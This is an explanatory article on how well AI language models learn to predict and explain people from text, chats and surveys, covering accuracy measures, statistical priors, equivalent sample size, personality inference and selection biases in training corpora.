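# How accurate a model of people can AI systems learn from text, conversations and developer traffic?

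## What it means for a machine to have a model of people

A model of people is whatever in a system lets it predict or explain what people think, say, want or do. Everyone has one, mostly unspoken, and psychologists and economists write theirs down as theories. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now have one too. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. People wrote most of that text, so a network that gets good at predicting it learns a lot about people.

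Researchers in marketing, political science, psychology and economics already use language models in place of survey respondents, for instance to fill in answers that a participant never gave or to simulate groups that are hard to reach (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026, *Item-Mean Surrogates*). Chatbots also use a model of people whenever they adapt an answer to the person asking. They learn that model from written text, conversations with users and the ratings of paid workers, none of which is a fair sample of human life. Its accuracy depends on which people it is meant to represent and how one measures it.

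### How a language model is made

Engineers begin with pretraining, for which they collect a very large body of text (web pages, books, forum posts, computer code) and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make the penalty smaller, and repeats this over the whole collection. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text.

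A network can lower its penalty by learning some psychology, although nothing in this procedure mentions it. Suppose the next word after "I have worked nights for three weeks, my neighbour drills every morning, and I am so" is "tired". A network that has learned only grammar might give "tired" a probability of 0.05, for a penalty of 3.0. One that has also learned how lack of sleep affects people might give it 0.6, for a penalty of 0.5. Inferring facts about the particular writer also lowers the penalty. In a letter of complaint to a landlord, the opening lines hold clues to whether the writer is frightened or furious and whether they want a repair or a refund, and the wording of the last paragraph depends on these things.

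*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) claims that a model that predicts the next word sometimes infers approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's writer and of other people the text mentions. However, the paper also collects errors by the models of its day, such as grammatical passages that no author with coherent beliefs or goals would have written. Today's models make far fewer of these errors, but the training method still imposes a limit. A fact about people lowers the training penalty only if it changes which words are likely, so training does not reward the network for representing feelings that never show in people's writing.

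A base model makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with five more questions. Engineers therefore train the network further, in a stage called post-training. They use examples of good answers, paid workers' comparisons of answers, and problems with checkable solutions, which teach it to reason step by step. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character the user talks to. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is confident that this account captures an important part of how assistants behave. It is less sure that the account is complete, because post-training might also give a system goals of its own beyond producing plausible text. Anthropic also expects that longer and more intensive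 post-training could make assistants less like characters.

If the account is even roughly right, a chatbot has a model of many kinds of people but talks as one invented character. Asking that character about its own tastes is therefore a poor way to find out what the chatbot's model of people contains.

### One gamble and several questions

In a hypothetical example, people choose between a sure $50 and a coin flip that pays $120 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip pays $60 on average, but 65 of every 100 people take the sure $50.

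A chatbot can give different answers about a choice between a sure $50 and a coin flip for $120, depending on whose choice it is asked about. Asked "What would you choose?", a typical assistant can calculate that the flip is worth $60 on average and take it. Asked "What do most people choose?", the same model can correctly answer that most take the $50. Asked "What will Maria choose?" and told that Maria plays poker every weekend, it may predict the flip. The three answers are consistent because they are about different people, although the "person" in the first answer is a character that a company designed.

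Experiments confirm that the answer to the first question depends heavily on the character. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares the risky choices of 20 language models with those of human subjects and those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff, and so would take Maria's coin flip every time. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimates attitudes to risk from a gambling task. It found that one GPT model and Gemini were risk-averse, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second GPT model were strongly risk-seeking. The results of a survey of "what AI would choose" would therefore depend on which models it tested.

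A model's choices also depend on its instructions. *More Than Just Style* (2026) gave the same models two contrasting personality preferences, labeled T and F, and had them choose between machines with uncertain payoffs. The small model Llama 3.2 3B picked the machine with the shorter track record 84.2% of the time under T and 31.3% of the time under F. In another test, the experimenters wrote the average payoff next to each gamble without changing the odds or prizes. This changed 82.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's choices under T and 50.0% under F. Adding "worth $60 on average" to the coin flip could also change a model's choice.

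Researchers either ask a model to predict a person's choice or tell it to choose as that person would. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave two ChatGPT models the age, gender, education and income of each participant in a study and had them predict what that participant chose. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) includes prompts that tell the model to behave like a person with a described personality and make the choice itself. Some versions ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 or a percentage preference in place of a bare answer. A persona prompt is a description of a person given to a model so that it will answer as that person would.

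A system can imitate people convincingly and still predict their individual choices less accurately than a constant guess would, because imitation and prediction call for different outputs. Suppose a system answers the question for each of a hundred strangers about whom nothing is known. To imitate the crowd well, it should take the $50 about 65 times and flip the coin about 35 times. To predict each stranger's choice as accurately as possible, it should answer "the $50" every time, which would be right about 65 times. If the imitated answers were used as predictions, with the 35 flips assigned at random, they would be right only 0.65² + 0.35² of the time, or about 54.5%.

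Explaining is harder still. Maria may take the $50 because her rent is due tomorrow, or because she dislikes gambling on principle. Both explanations predict today's choice equally well, but they predict different choices next week, after payday, or if the prize rises to $500. Explaining a choice means correctly predicting what the person would do in such changed cases. A record of choices made under one set of conditions may fit several explanations, which is an especially serious problem when a machine has to work out people's goals. In one experiment, GPT-4 forecast the results of social science studies. It often ranked the treatments correctly but put their effects at about twice their real size. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, says of this experiment that a system that predicts responses does not necessarily understand behaviour.

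The coin flip also shows that "people" can mean several things. A model answers questions about people in general from all of its training text. For a group, such as nurses or people over seventy, it has what members wrote and what others wrote about them, and the two can disagree. A private individual such as Maria appears nowhere in the training text, or nowhere that a model could connect with her, so almost everything specific about her must come from the prompt. The user is also an individual but seldom supplies a description, so the model has to infer the user's age, knowledge or mood from how they write. The model's answer can also change what it is predicting, since a user who reads that the flip is the better bet may take it.

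### Three levels of accuracy

Ahn and his co-authors split a person's answer to a question, or item, into two parts. One is the item mean, the average human answer to that item. The other is the person's deviation from it:

answer = item mean + deviation

They then distinguish three levels of what they call fidelity. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each item to match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity requires the predictions to have the same spread and shape around that average as the human answers. Individual fidelity also requires each person's predicted deviation from the average to match their actual deviation.

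A made-up example with three people shows the difference. Each person rates their willingness to take the coin flip and their trust in strangers from 0 to 10. One set of predictions has the right numbers for each question but assigns them to the wrong people. Another gives everyone the average answer to each question.

| | Flip: own answer | Flip: shuffled | Flip: item mean | Trust: own answer | Trust: shuffled | Trust: item mean |
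|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Tom | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Aisha | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The shuffled predictions contain the same values as the human answers, 1, 3 and 8 for the flip and 3, 7 and 8 for trust, so their averages (4 and 6), spread and shape all match. A researcher who only wanted to chart the distribution of answers could use them in place of the real data. But they are useless for predicting how a particular person, such as Maria, would answer. The most cautious of the three people is predicted to be the most willing to gamble, and within each question the correlation between predicted and actual deviations is −0.5.

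The item-mean predictions fail differently, because they give everyone the same answer to a given question and so contain no information about any individual. Yet their average error is 2.3 points, against 4.0 for the shuffled set, and on a ten-point scale one could report that as "77% accurate". Across all six answers they also correlate positively with the truth (0.36), because trust gets higher ratings than gambling. The correlation would be higher if the questions' averages were further apart. Ahn and colleagues point out both effects and conclude that such a score means little until one compares it with the item mean's score. To see whether a system tells people apart, one has to compute the correlation separately within each question.

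Few published studies go that far. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people, 52 of which applied the predictions empirically. By their criteria, 35 of the 52 checked only item means (the average answer to each question), and 11 checked distributions. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions, but none reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers. Headlines about AI simulating people are most likely based on a model getting some averages roughly right.

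A model that predicts only what people do on average may be enough, depending on its use. A shop choosing between two slogans only needs to know which one most customers will prefer, but a doctor's AI assistant that has to guess whether a particular patient will accept a risky operation mostly needs to know how that patient differs from the average.

### Whether there is a human nature to get right

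The idea of a model of people in general draws on an older idea, that humans share a nature. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether they do, and the answer affects what an accurate model would have to contain.

David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that it is a mistake to base anything on human nature. Species evolve by natural selection, which needs variation, so a species whose members all share a fixed set of traits is very unlikely. If every living human shared some trait, that would be largely an accident of the moment. Ramsey's short book *Human Nature* reduces the argument to two premises, that the human species has no essence and that natures are essences. An essence here means a set of inner properties that all humans and only humans must have. In biology, descent determines species membership instead. Ramsey compares species to branches grafted on to one tree, where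 an odd round fruit on the pear branch is still a pear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* gives the example of people who lack legs, inner organs or the capacity for language, who remain biologically human.

On Hull's view, a machine's model of people can be accurate about a particular population at a particular time, but there is no timeless description of people for it to match. Applying the model to people outside the data requires separate evidence.

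In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Machery (2008) accepts the first premise and drops the second. He defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved, such as walking on two legs, being able to speak, and reacting with fear to a sudden noise. These properties need not be universal, unique to humans, permanent, or good. He compares a description of human nature to a field guide to birds, which lists what a species is typically like. His definition excludes traits that come in two distinct types, because most humans do not share either type. A mating psychology that differed between men and women would be one example. The definition also excludes the belief that water is wet, because people learn it for themselves, even though nearly everybody holds it.

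An accurate picture in Machery's sense must therefore capture what most people have in common, and item means are a weak guide to this. In the table, the average willingness to flip the coin is 4, but nobody answered 4. The picture must also explain why a trait is common. Text may show that nearly everyone fears sudden noises and thinks water is wet, but how often each appears in writing does not show which one has an evolutionary history.

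Some philosophers doubt that evolved traits can be separated from learned ones. Ramsey, in *Trait bin and trait cluster accounts of human nature*, argues that evolved capacities probably help to form even the belief about water, and that any sorting of traits into a "nature" bin and a remainder will be arbitrary. He adds that the majority rule excludes too much. Fewer than half of all humans go through menopause, so the rule would leave it out of human nature, although it is one of the more striking features of the species. Machery grants that evolution contributes causally to every common trait, but answers that only some traits are modifications of older ones, as human shame probably is of an emotion in the ancestors we share with the great apes. He can reply to the objection about the majority rule that the social sciences already spend most of their effort on differences, and that a word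 for the similarities is worth having.

In his 2009 lecture *Reconstructing Human Nature*, Griffiths argued that evolution produces diversity as well as uniformity. No human can make vitamin C, because a mutation disabled the ability in fruit-eating ancestors who didn't need it. But only some adults can digest lactose, and that difference also evolved. Many organisms also have evolved mechanisms that make them develop differently in different environments. Griffiths concluded that "Human nature includes human diversity," and that the environment in which people grow up, including their culture, helps explain it. By this standard, a machine that assigned everyone the mean answer to each item would miss the differences between people, so a model of people needs at least distributional fidelity.

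Ramsey's standard is stricter still, because he says human nature lies in the way traits go together within and across human lives, including lives that people could have led but did not. The table can illustrate the first part, how traits go together. Among its three people, those who avoid the gamble trust strangers most, and the correlation between the two answers is almost exactly −1. In the shuffled predictions the correlation reverses to +0.58, although each column still has a perfect distribution. Critics object that counting every possible human life makes the view so permissive that it is empty. Ramsey replies that the patterns are quite specific: a baseball can do many things, but how far it flies when a bat hits it at a given speed and angle is a definite fact about baseballs.

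The reply seems right, and it makes his standard the hardest of the four for a machine that learns from text to meet. Such a machine can learn which traits go together in the lives that people wrote about. It has to extrapolate to the lives they might have led under other conditions, and for that it needs to be able to explain people as well as predict them.

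## Learning about people from few observations

A learner that already knows how people vary can predict a stranger fairly well from a few facts, because most of what it needs to know is true of people in general. Without that knowledge, it could not do this no matter how good its methods were. Statisticians call what a learner knows before it sees new data its prior, and they can calculate how much a prior helps.

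### The arithmetic of a prior

Suppose psychologists have a test of willingness to take risks, with scores from 0 to 100. People's true scores average 50 and have a variance of 60 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Any single result also contains noise, because a person may be in an odd mood or misread a question, and the noise has a variance of 40. Tom takes the test once and scores 65. Part of his 15 points above the average is probably real and part is luck, and the two variances determine the split:

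estimate = average + *w* × (Tom's result − average), where *w* = 60 / (60 + 40/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of times Tom has taken the test. Before he takes any test, the weight is zero and the best estimate of his true score is the item mean, 50. After one score of 65, the weight is 0.60 and the estimate is 59. If he takes the test three times and averages 65, some of the noise cancels out, so the weight rises to 0.82 and the estimate to 62.3.

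Taking Tom's single result at face value gives an expected squared error of 40, against 24 for the weighted estimate. After twenty tests the errors are 2.0 and 1.94, so the prior hardly matters. The weight equals *n* / (*n* + 0.67), so the prior counts as much as two-thirds of a test. It counts for far more when observations are noisier, as single chat messages would be. With a noise variance of 1,000, the prior counts as much as about 17 messages, and a learner would need 25 messages to learn as much about Tom as it would from one test.

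A learner that starts from nothing has none of the three numbers in the formula. It cannot tell whether 65 is high or low, or whether Tom would score close to 65 tomorrow. Testing a thousand people once each would give it the average and the total variance of 100. But the total would also be 100 if true differences had a variance of 10 and noise a variance of 90, and then Tom's single result should get a weight of only 0.10. To tell these cases apart, the learner has to test the same people at least twice and see how well their results agree. Acquiring a prior therefore takes a lot of data about many people, and only after that can the learner use it to judge a new person from few observations.

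This holds only if the observations measure the quantity one wants to predict. Suppose one uses tests of Tom's willingness to take risks to predict how far he trusts strangers, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.3 and the same variance. One then has to multiply every weight by 0.3, so a single risk test gets a weight of 0.18, three get 0.25, and a thousand get no more than 0.30. Even perfect knowledge of Tom's attitude to risk would account for only 9% of the variance in trust. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that pushes all the observations in the same direction, as selection bias can.

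### Predicting values from eight questions

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) built a system with a prior of this kind and measured how few questions it needed. They used the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics, trust and immigration. They trained a network on the answers of 3,956 American and British respondents to compress a person's answers into 32 numbers, each with an uncertainty. For 848 other respondents, the system then chose questions one at a time from a pool of 131, each time picking the one it estimated would be most informative about the answers it had to predict. Each respondent's profile steered a small language model, Llama 3 8B, towards the answers that respondent would give.

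Asking one question produced 43.5% of the accuracy gain from a respondent's full set of answers, and asking two produced 70.1%. The system stopped on its own after about eight questions, with 93.5% of the gain. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, achieved at most 42%. A few questions can achieve this much because people's values are correlated. The main dimension the system used to separate people combined religiosity, traditional morality and opposition to immigration, so an answer about one of these helps predict the others.

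The system's lead over the best version of the adaptive test, 93.5% against 42.2%, amounted to only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy. This suggests that even the full questionnaire improved accuracy by only about three points. The system would have made most of its correct predictions about a stranger just from knowing how people in general answer.

The gain was also small when the system had to predict opinions on topics the questions didn't cover. In a second survey, of 858 Americans, Xu and colleagues predicted opinions on medicine, science and risk from 18 answers about the world in general, such as whether it is a dangerous place. Knowing a person's answers raised accuracy by 1.8 points, to 63.2%. When they applied the network from the first survey to this one, they moved each person's profile part of the way back towards the average, the same correction made to Tom's score. They caution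 that survey answers are not the same as behaviour, since people's general values only modestly predict what they do.

### Equivalent sample size

In Tom's case the prior was worth two-thirds of a test. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, put a comparable figure on what a language model knows about people before it sees any data from the task at hand. Their unit is the number of other people in a dataset, where Tom's was repeated tests of one person. A language model's equivalent sample size, *N\**, is the smallest number of people whose data an ordinary statistical model needs in order to predict as accurately as the language model does:

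*N\** = the smallest *N* for which *e*(*N*) ≤ *e*(LLM)

Here *e*(*N*) is the statistical model's expected error after training on *N* people, and *e*(LLM) is the error of the language model, which gets no examples from the dataset.

The researchers applied this in four steps to GPT-4 and the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968.

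1. They turned each respondent's record into a persona prompt, for example a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child, an engineering job and excellent health. They asked GPT-4 whether this person owns or rents a home, and compared its answers with the real ones over the whole dataset. This gives *e*(LLM).
2. They chose a training size, say 50, and cut the dataset into blocks of 50 people. They trained the statistical model on one block, tested it on everyone outside that block, did the same for every other block and averaged the errors. Repeating this for larger and larger blocks gives a curve of *e*(*N*), which should fall as *N* grows.
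3. They read off the size at which the curve comes down to GPT-4's error. This is the estimate of *N\**.
4. Both errors come from a finite sample, so they also computed a lower bound. Starting from the smallest size, they tested whether the statistical model was still significantly worse than GPT-4, and moved up until they could no longer show that it was. The true *N\** is then at least as large as the resulting number, with 95% confidence.

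Running many tests in step 4 does not raise the risk of a false result, as it normally would, provided that more training data never makes the statistical model worse. Under that condition, the bound can be too high only if the test is wrong at the first training-set size where the statistical model has really caught up.

Gao and colleagues used the lasso, a regression that drops uninformative variables, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. For yes-or-no outcomes, they used a version of the lasso designed for them. The results varied widely between outcomes.

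| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Lower bound on *N\**, lasso | Lower bound on *N\**, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeownership | 24% wrong | 676 | 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean squared) | 20 | 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 had its lowest error rate on smoking, but the test did not show that its knowledge there was worth more than one person's data. A low error rate is easy to achieve when one answer is much more common than the other. If 13% of respondents smoked, for instance, assuming that everyone is like one randomly chosen respondent would also give a low error rate, about 23%, and assuming that nobody smokes would give 13%. GPT-4 made slightly more errors on homeownership, but a statistical model needed data on hundreds of people to do as well.

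The figures are lower bounds, so the true number for the wage result is at least 20 and could be much higher. They also depend on the statistical model used for comparison. A poor model needs data from more people to match the language model, which makes the language model look more knowledgeable. If the statistical model is too rigid, it may never match the language model, in which case *N\** is infinite. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the homeownership result, because GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023 and the survey wave came out in October 2024.

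Language models newer than GPT-4 have not made task data redundant. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 32 prediction tasks from six American household surveys. On numeric outcomes such as spending, the best language model's error was 12.2% lower than the error from assuming that nothing had changed since the last survey. Decision trees trained on each task lowered the error by 19%, and they ranked first on most tasks. The equivalent sample size of today's best models is therefore still finite for much of household behaviour.

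No language model beat the no-change rule on tasks that asked for the probabilities people themselves assign to events, such as losing their job. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models underestimating how persistent beliefs are. In the four basic tasks of this type, 26.9% of the answers exactly repeated the household's previous answer. In the terms of Tom's test, the models seem to have given too little weight to the person's own record.

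### Personality from likes and chats

The best-known evidence that a machine can judge personality from limited data comes from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015). *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted each volunteer's results from the pages they had liked on Facebook, and the volunteers' Facebook friends judged them by filling in a questionnaire. The correlation with the volunteers' own answers was 0.56 for the computer's judgments and 0.49 for the friends'. Squared, these correlations show that the judgments accounted for about 31% and 24% of the variance. Stanford University (2015) reports that only spouses came close to the computer's accuracy.

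Youyou and colleagues measured accuracy against what people said about themselves, which may favour a computer that works from Likes, since people choose those themselves too. But they also checked the judgments against substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and the computer again did better than the friends. For some of these outcomes, it did better than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores.

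*Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* describes the computer model as a lasso regression. The model therefore started with no information about what liking a particular band or brand indicates about a person, and learned this from other volunteers' questionnaires. It could assess a new person from a short list of Likes because its makers had already fitted it to a very large sample, which supplied the prior.

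Language models may get that prior from pretraining instead. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues gave models such as ChatGPT and Claude short video diaries or recordings of people's passing thoughts, and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each speaker would. The models had no examples to learn from, and the study had only about 160 participants. The models' scores still came very close to the participants' own, according to the University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. The announcement also claims that the models often did better than friends and family, but then states that the study did not test this, so it offers no usable comparison with human judges.

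Other results are weaker. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) had three language models note the emotional tone and revealing phrases in 555 interviews, then rate each speaker's traits from 1 to 5. It stresses that current models are limited at this task. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an average correlation of 0.37 for InterviewBERT, a language model trained on over three million answers from job interviews. That is well below what Facebook friends achieved in 2015, although the people and the questionnaires were different.

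Chat histories are longer than interviews but reveal less per line, because most people open a chatbot to get something done. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people, about 93 per person, and trained a small language model to infer the users' personality traits from them. If each chat reflected the trait being inferred, with as much noise as the messages in the earlier example, 93 chats would get a weight of 0.85, more than three personality tests would get. If chats mostly reflect a person's job instead, another thousand will mostly improve the estimate of the job.

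### A thousand exchanges and no prior

A thousand exchanges between people and a chatbot, at about fifty words each, contain 50,000 words. A learner with no prior about humans and no knowledge of the language could use them to learn which words are common and which tend to follow which, but it would need far more text to learn what the words mean.

Suppose the learner can already read. This assumes a lot, because nobody can understand "sorry" or "my boss" without knowing a good deal about people. The learner can then estimate how common things are by counting them. If 300 of the thousand exchanges are requests for help with a computer program, the true share is probably between 27% and 33%. If none contains a threat, threats probably occur in fewer than 0.3% of exchanges. Both estimates require the thousand exchanges to be a random sample and apply only to exchanges from the same source.

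The learner can conclude much less about the people who wrote the exchanges. If a thousand people contributed one exchange each, it has the same problem as with the single risk tests, since someone who writes rudely may be a rude person or may have had a bad day. Ten exchanges each from a hundred people would let it tell the two apart. But it still could not work out how rude users treat their colleagues, or whether polite users are really grateful, because the data records neither. The Facebook researchers could interpret Likes only because they also had a questionnaire from every volunteer.

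A thousand cases with known outcomes would be much more useful. The nearest real equivalents of this learner are the statistical models that Gao and colleagues trained, which started with no information about homeowners and needed data on at least 590 people to match GPT-4. A thousand might be enough for a narrow question like that one. But the survey's designers had made even those models' task easier by choosing to record age, marriage and health, each in its own column. A learner working from raw text has to discover which features matter. If it checks 10,000 features unrelated to the outcome, about 500 will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

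A language model reading the same thousand exchanges has a rich prior, but that prior may describe other people. Suppose the average risk score of 50 came from one population, and the people the model is now assessing average 60. Its estimates would be 4 points too low on average after one test per person, and 1.8 points too low after three. Further observations of each person would shrink the error, but a chatbot with only a few lines from its user must rely almost entirely on the prior.

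## Which people the training text describes

Language models get their prior from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but the people and events in that text differ from those missing from it. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias, and it can make even a very large record poor evidence about people.

### Millions of answers worth four hundred

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between the average in a record and the average in the whole population:

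error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people in the record, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, a measure of how much it varies between people. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between that quantity and being in the record (1 for people who are in it, 0 for everyone else). If a lottery decides who gets recorded, ρ is close to zero, typically about 0.00005 for American voters.

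Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He made a rough guess that all the late polls together reached 1% of the 231.6 million eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large survey that he could check against the actual vote, he estimated that ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that exactly half of all voters supported Trump, which makes σ 0.5. Then:

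error = −0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

If 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered, that slight difference in willingness to respond would make the polls put Trump at 47.5% when the truth was 50%. A random sample of *m* voters has a typical error of 0.5/√*m*, which is also 2.5 percentage points when *m* is 400. The 2.3 million answers are therefore about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample. The comparison overstates the accuracy of small polls a little because, as *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) specifies, all 400 voters would have to respond fully and truthfully, which rarely happens.

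Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't reduce the error. With ten times as many, 9.5% of Trump's supporters and 10.5% of the others would respond, and his share would still come out at 47.5%. In the formula, the square root falls from 9.95 to 3, but ρ grows from 0.005 to 0.017 and cancels the gain. A pollster who assumed a random sample would calculate a margin of error of 0.02 percentage points, down from less than 0.1, and so would be more confident in the same wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

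The bias can also last for years. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeated the calculation on a poll for the 2024 election and found a correlation of about −0.0044 for Trump, almost the same as in 2016. Adjusting for who voted shrank the correlation to −0.0030.

More data does help if it includes people whom the earlier data missed. Meng compares a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate to administrative records that cover 80% of the population, and concludes that the records are probably more trustworthy. He would no longer be confident of this at 50% coverage. But nobody can calculate ρ from the recorded data alone, because it includes only people who were recorded. Meng needed the election result to calculate it. Pollsters can reduce the error by giving more weight to the kinds of people who seldom respond, but they need to know how seldom those people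 respond, and nobody knows the equivalent rates for web text.

The formula also assumes that the recorded values are true. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes this point about surveys, where the correlation accounts only for errors due to who was sampled. This limit matters more for text, because people boast, joke and make things up when they write.

### How life becomes a corpus

A corpus is the collection of text that engineers train a model on. It describes an event only if somebody writes about that event in a language the engineers want, on a site they can copy, and the page passes their filters.

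Most developers start from a crawl of the open web that overlaps with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an active minority of users writes most web content and that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries are over-represented in that minority.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million English-language websites in Common Crawl that had a page about their creator. Organisations ran three-quarters of the sites. About two million of the individuals' pages named an occupation or other social role, and more than half of these named one in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most common countries, followed by India, Canada and Australia. These figures leave out sites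 without such a page, and for a forum they describe the owner, who wrote few of the posts. But they suggest that much of what looks like ordinary people's writing comes from companies or people who make a living by getting attention.

People's choices about what to write distort the record further, an effect known as reporting bias. Suppose one train journey in a hundred arrives an hour late, and travellers post about one in ten of the late journeys but only one in a thousand of the punctual ones. Out of 100,000 journeys, the web would contain 100 posts about late trains and 99 about punctual ones. A reader who counted posts would conclude that about half of all trains run an hour late. In Meng's terms, the correlation between being late and being recorded is 0.22, more than forty times as strong as the correlation behind the pollsters' error. Selection of events can therefore distort the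 record far more than selection of voters, and it would occur even if the writers were perfectly representative.

Filtering by language narrows the corpus further. Engineers who want English text run a program that estimates how likely a page is to be English and discard pages below a threshold. The threshold was 0.65 for the RefinedWeb corpus and 0.99 for C4, which used a different program. Lucy and her co-authors found that such programs can discard English written in countries where it is not the main language, because they assume each page is in only one language. Some site owners also block AI companies' crawlers, and others, such as Reddit, sell access to their users' posts through an API. A model may therefore learn a lot from one forum and nothing from a similar one, for commercial reasons unrelated to who posts there.

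Finally, developers filter for quality. Some filters score a page by how closely it resembles a chosen model of good writing, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to. Others apply simple rules about length, repetition and symbols. Lucy and colleagues ran ten quality and language filters on pages from their websites. The rules that DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. They removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% of those by counsellors. Many of the discarded pages were mostly pictures, with little text besides product names. The share removed varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia, so the rules mainly change which activities the corpus describes.

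Filters can discard a lot of text and still miss much of what they are meant to remove. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a quality filter trained on pages linked by Reddit users discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other methods had marked as harmful.

### One dialect in twelve corpora

The effect of these steps on a particular group is clearest for speakers of African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier over 12 public corpora to find documents written in it. The classifier picked out between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the corpora, but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

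C4 exists in two versions, one of them filtered with a block list of offensive words. The filter removes about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million), but 37% of those that the classifier marked as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604). Deas and colleagues also tested 16 quality filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language, especially in text from social media or song lyrics.

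The documents that remain are a poor guide to how people talk. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics read 1,054 of the texts the classifier had selected from C4. They found features of African American Language in only 45% of the texts the classifier was least confident about, and in 23% of those it was most confident about. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The texts that did contain the dialect included hip hop lyrics and posts by companies' social media accounts. Deas and colleagues conclude that more than a quarter of the texts may be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes. That estimate is weak because the three readers hardly agreed about which texts were stereotyped, though they agreed much more about whether a native speaker had written a text.

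All of this evidence comes from published corpora. Companies disclose little about the data used to train their leading models, so similar losses in that data are likely but unconfirmed.

### Whose answers models resemble

Models' answers might lean towards the populations that the corpus favours, and two papers from 2023 argued that they do. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. They found large mismatches, which persisted when they told the models which group to speak for. The models that had learned from human ratings leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers with survey and test results from many countries. The resemblance fell as a country's cultural distance from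 the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70.

Those models are now several generations old, and later results come mostly from the populations that text describes best. The surveys behind the figures on values, homeownership and household spending in the previous section were all American or British. Language models have done less well in recent tests elsewhere. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) cites SocioBench, which contains over 480,000 people's answers to the International Social Survey Programme from more than 30 countries. Models predicted 30–40% of the answers correctly, and their accuracy varied considerably between demographic groups.

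This accuracy score needs a baseline, such as the score from always giving each country's most common answer. It also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A model could be equally poor at predicting Americans and Indonesians because individuals are hard to predict anywhere. Demonstrating a cultural bias requires showing that the model's errors for one country are shifted towards another country's answers, as Atari and colleagues tried to do. The bias of older models is therefore well supported, but its size in today's models is uncertain.

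Garzón and colleagues' own experiment covered people over fifty in France, Germany and Spain. They gave a language model either seven facts about each person (country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status) or about 175 of the person's survey answers. With the seven facts, the model's answers bunched around the population average. The fuller records brought its answers closer to the real distribution, but it still gave too few extreme answers.

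### What people seldom write down

Some parts of life are missing from everyone's writing. People don't write down habits they hardly notice, such as which shoe they put on first, and they keep quiet about acts that would embarrass them or get them into trouble. They tell chatbots some things they would never publish, but chat logs, like published text, leave out what people do without describing it.

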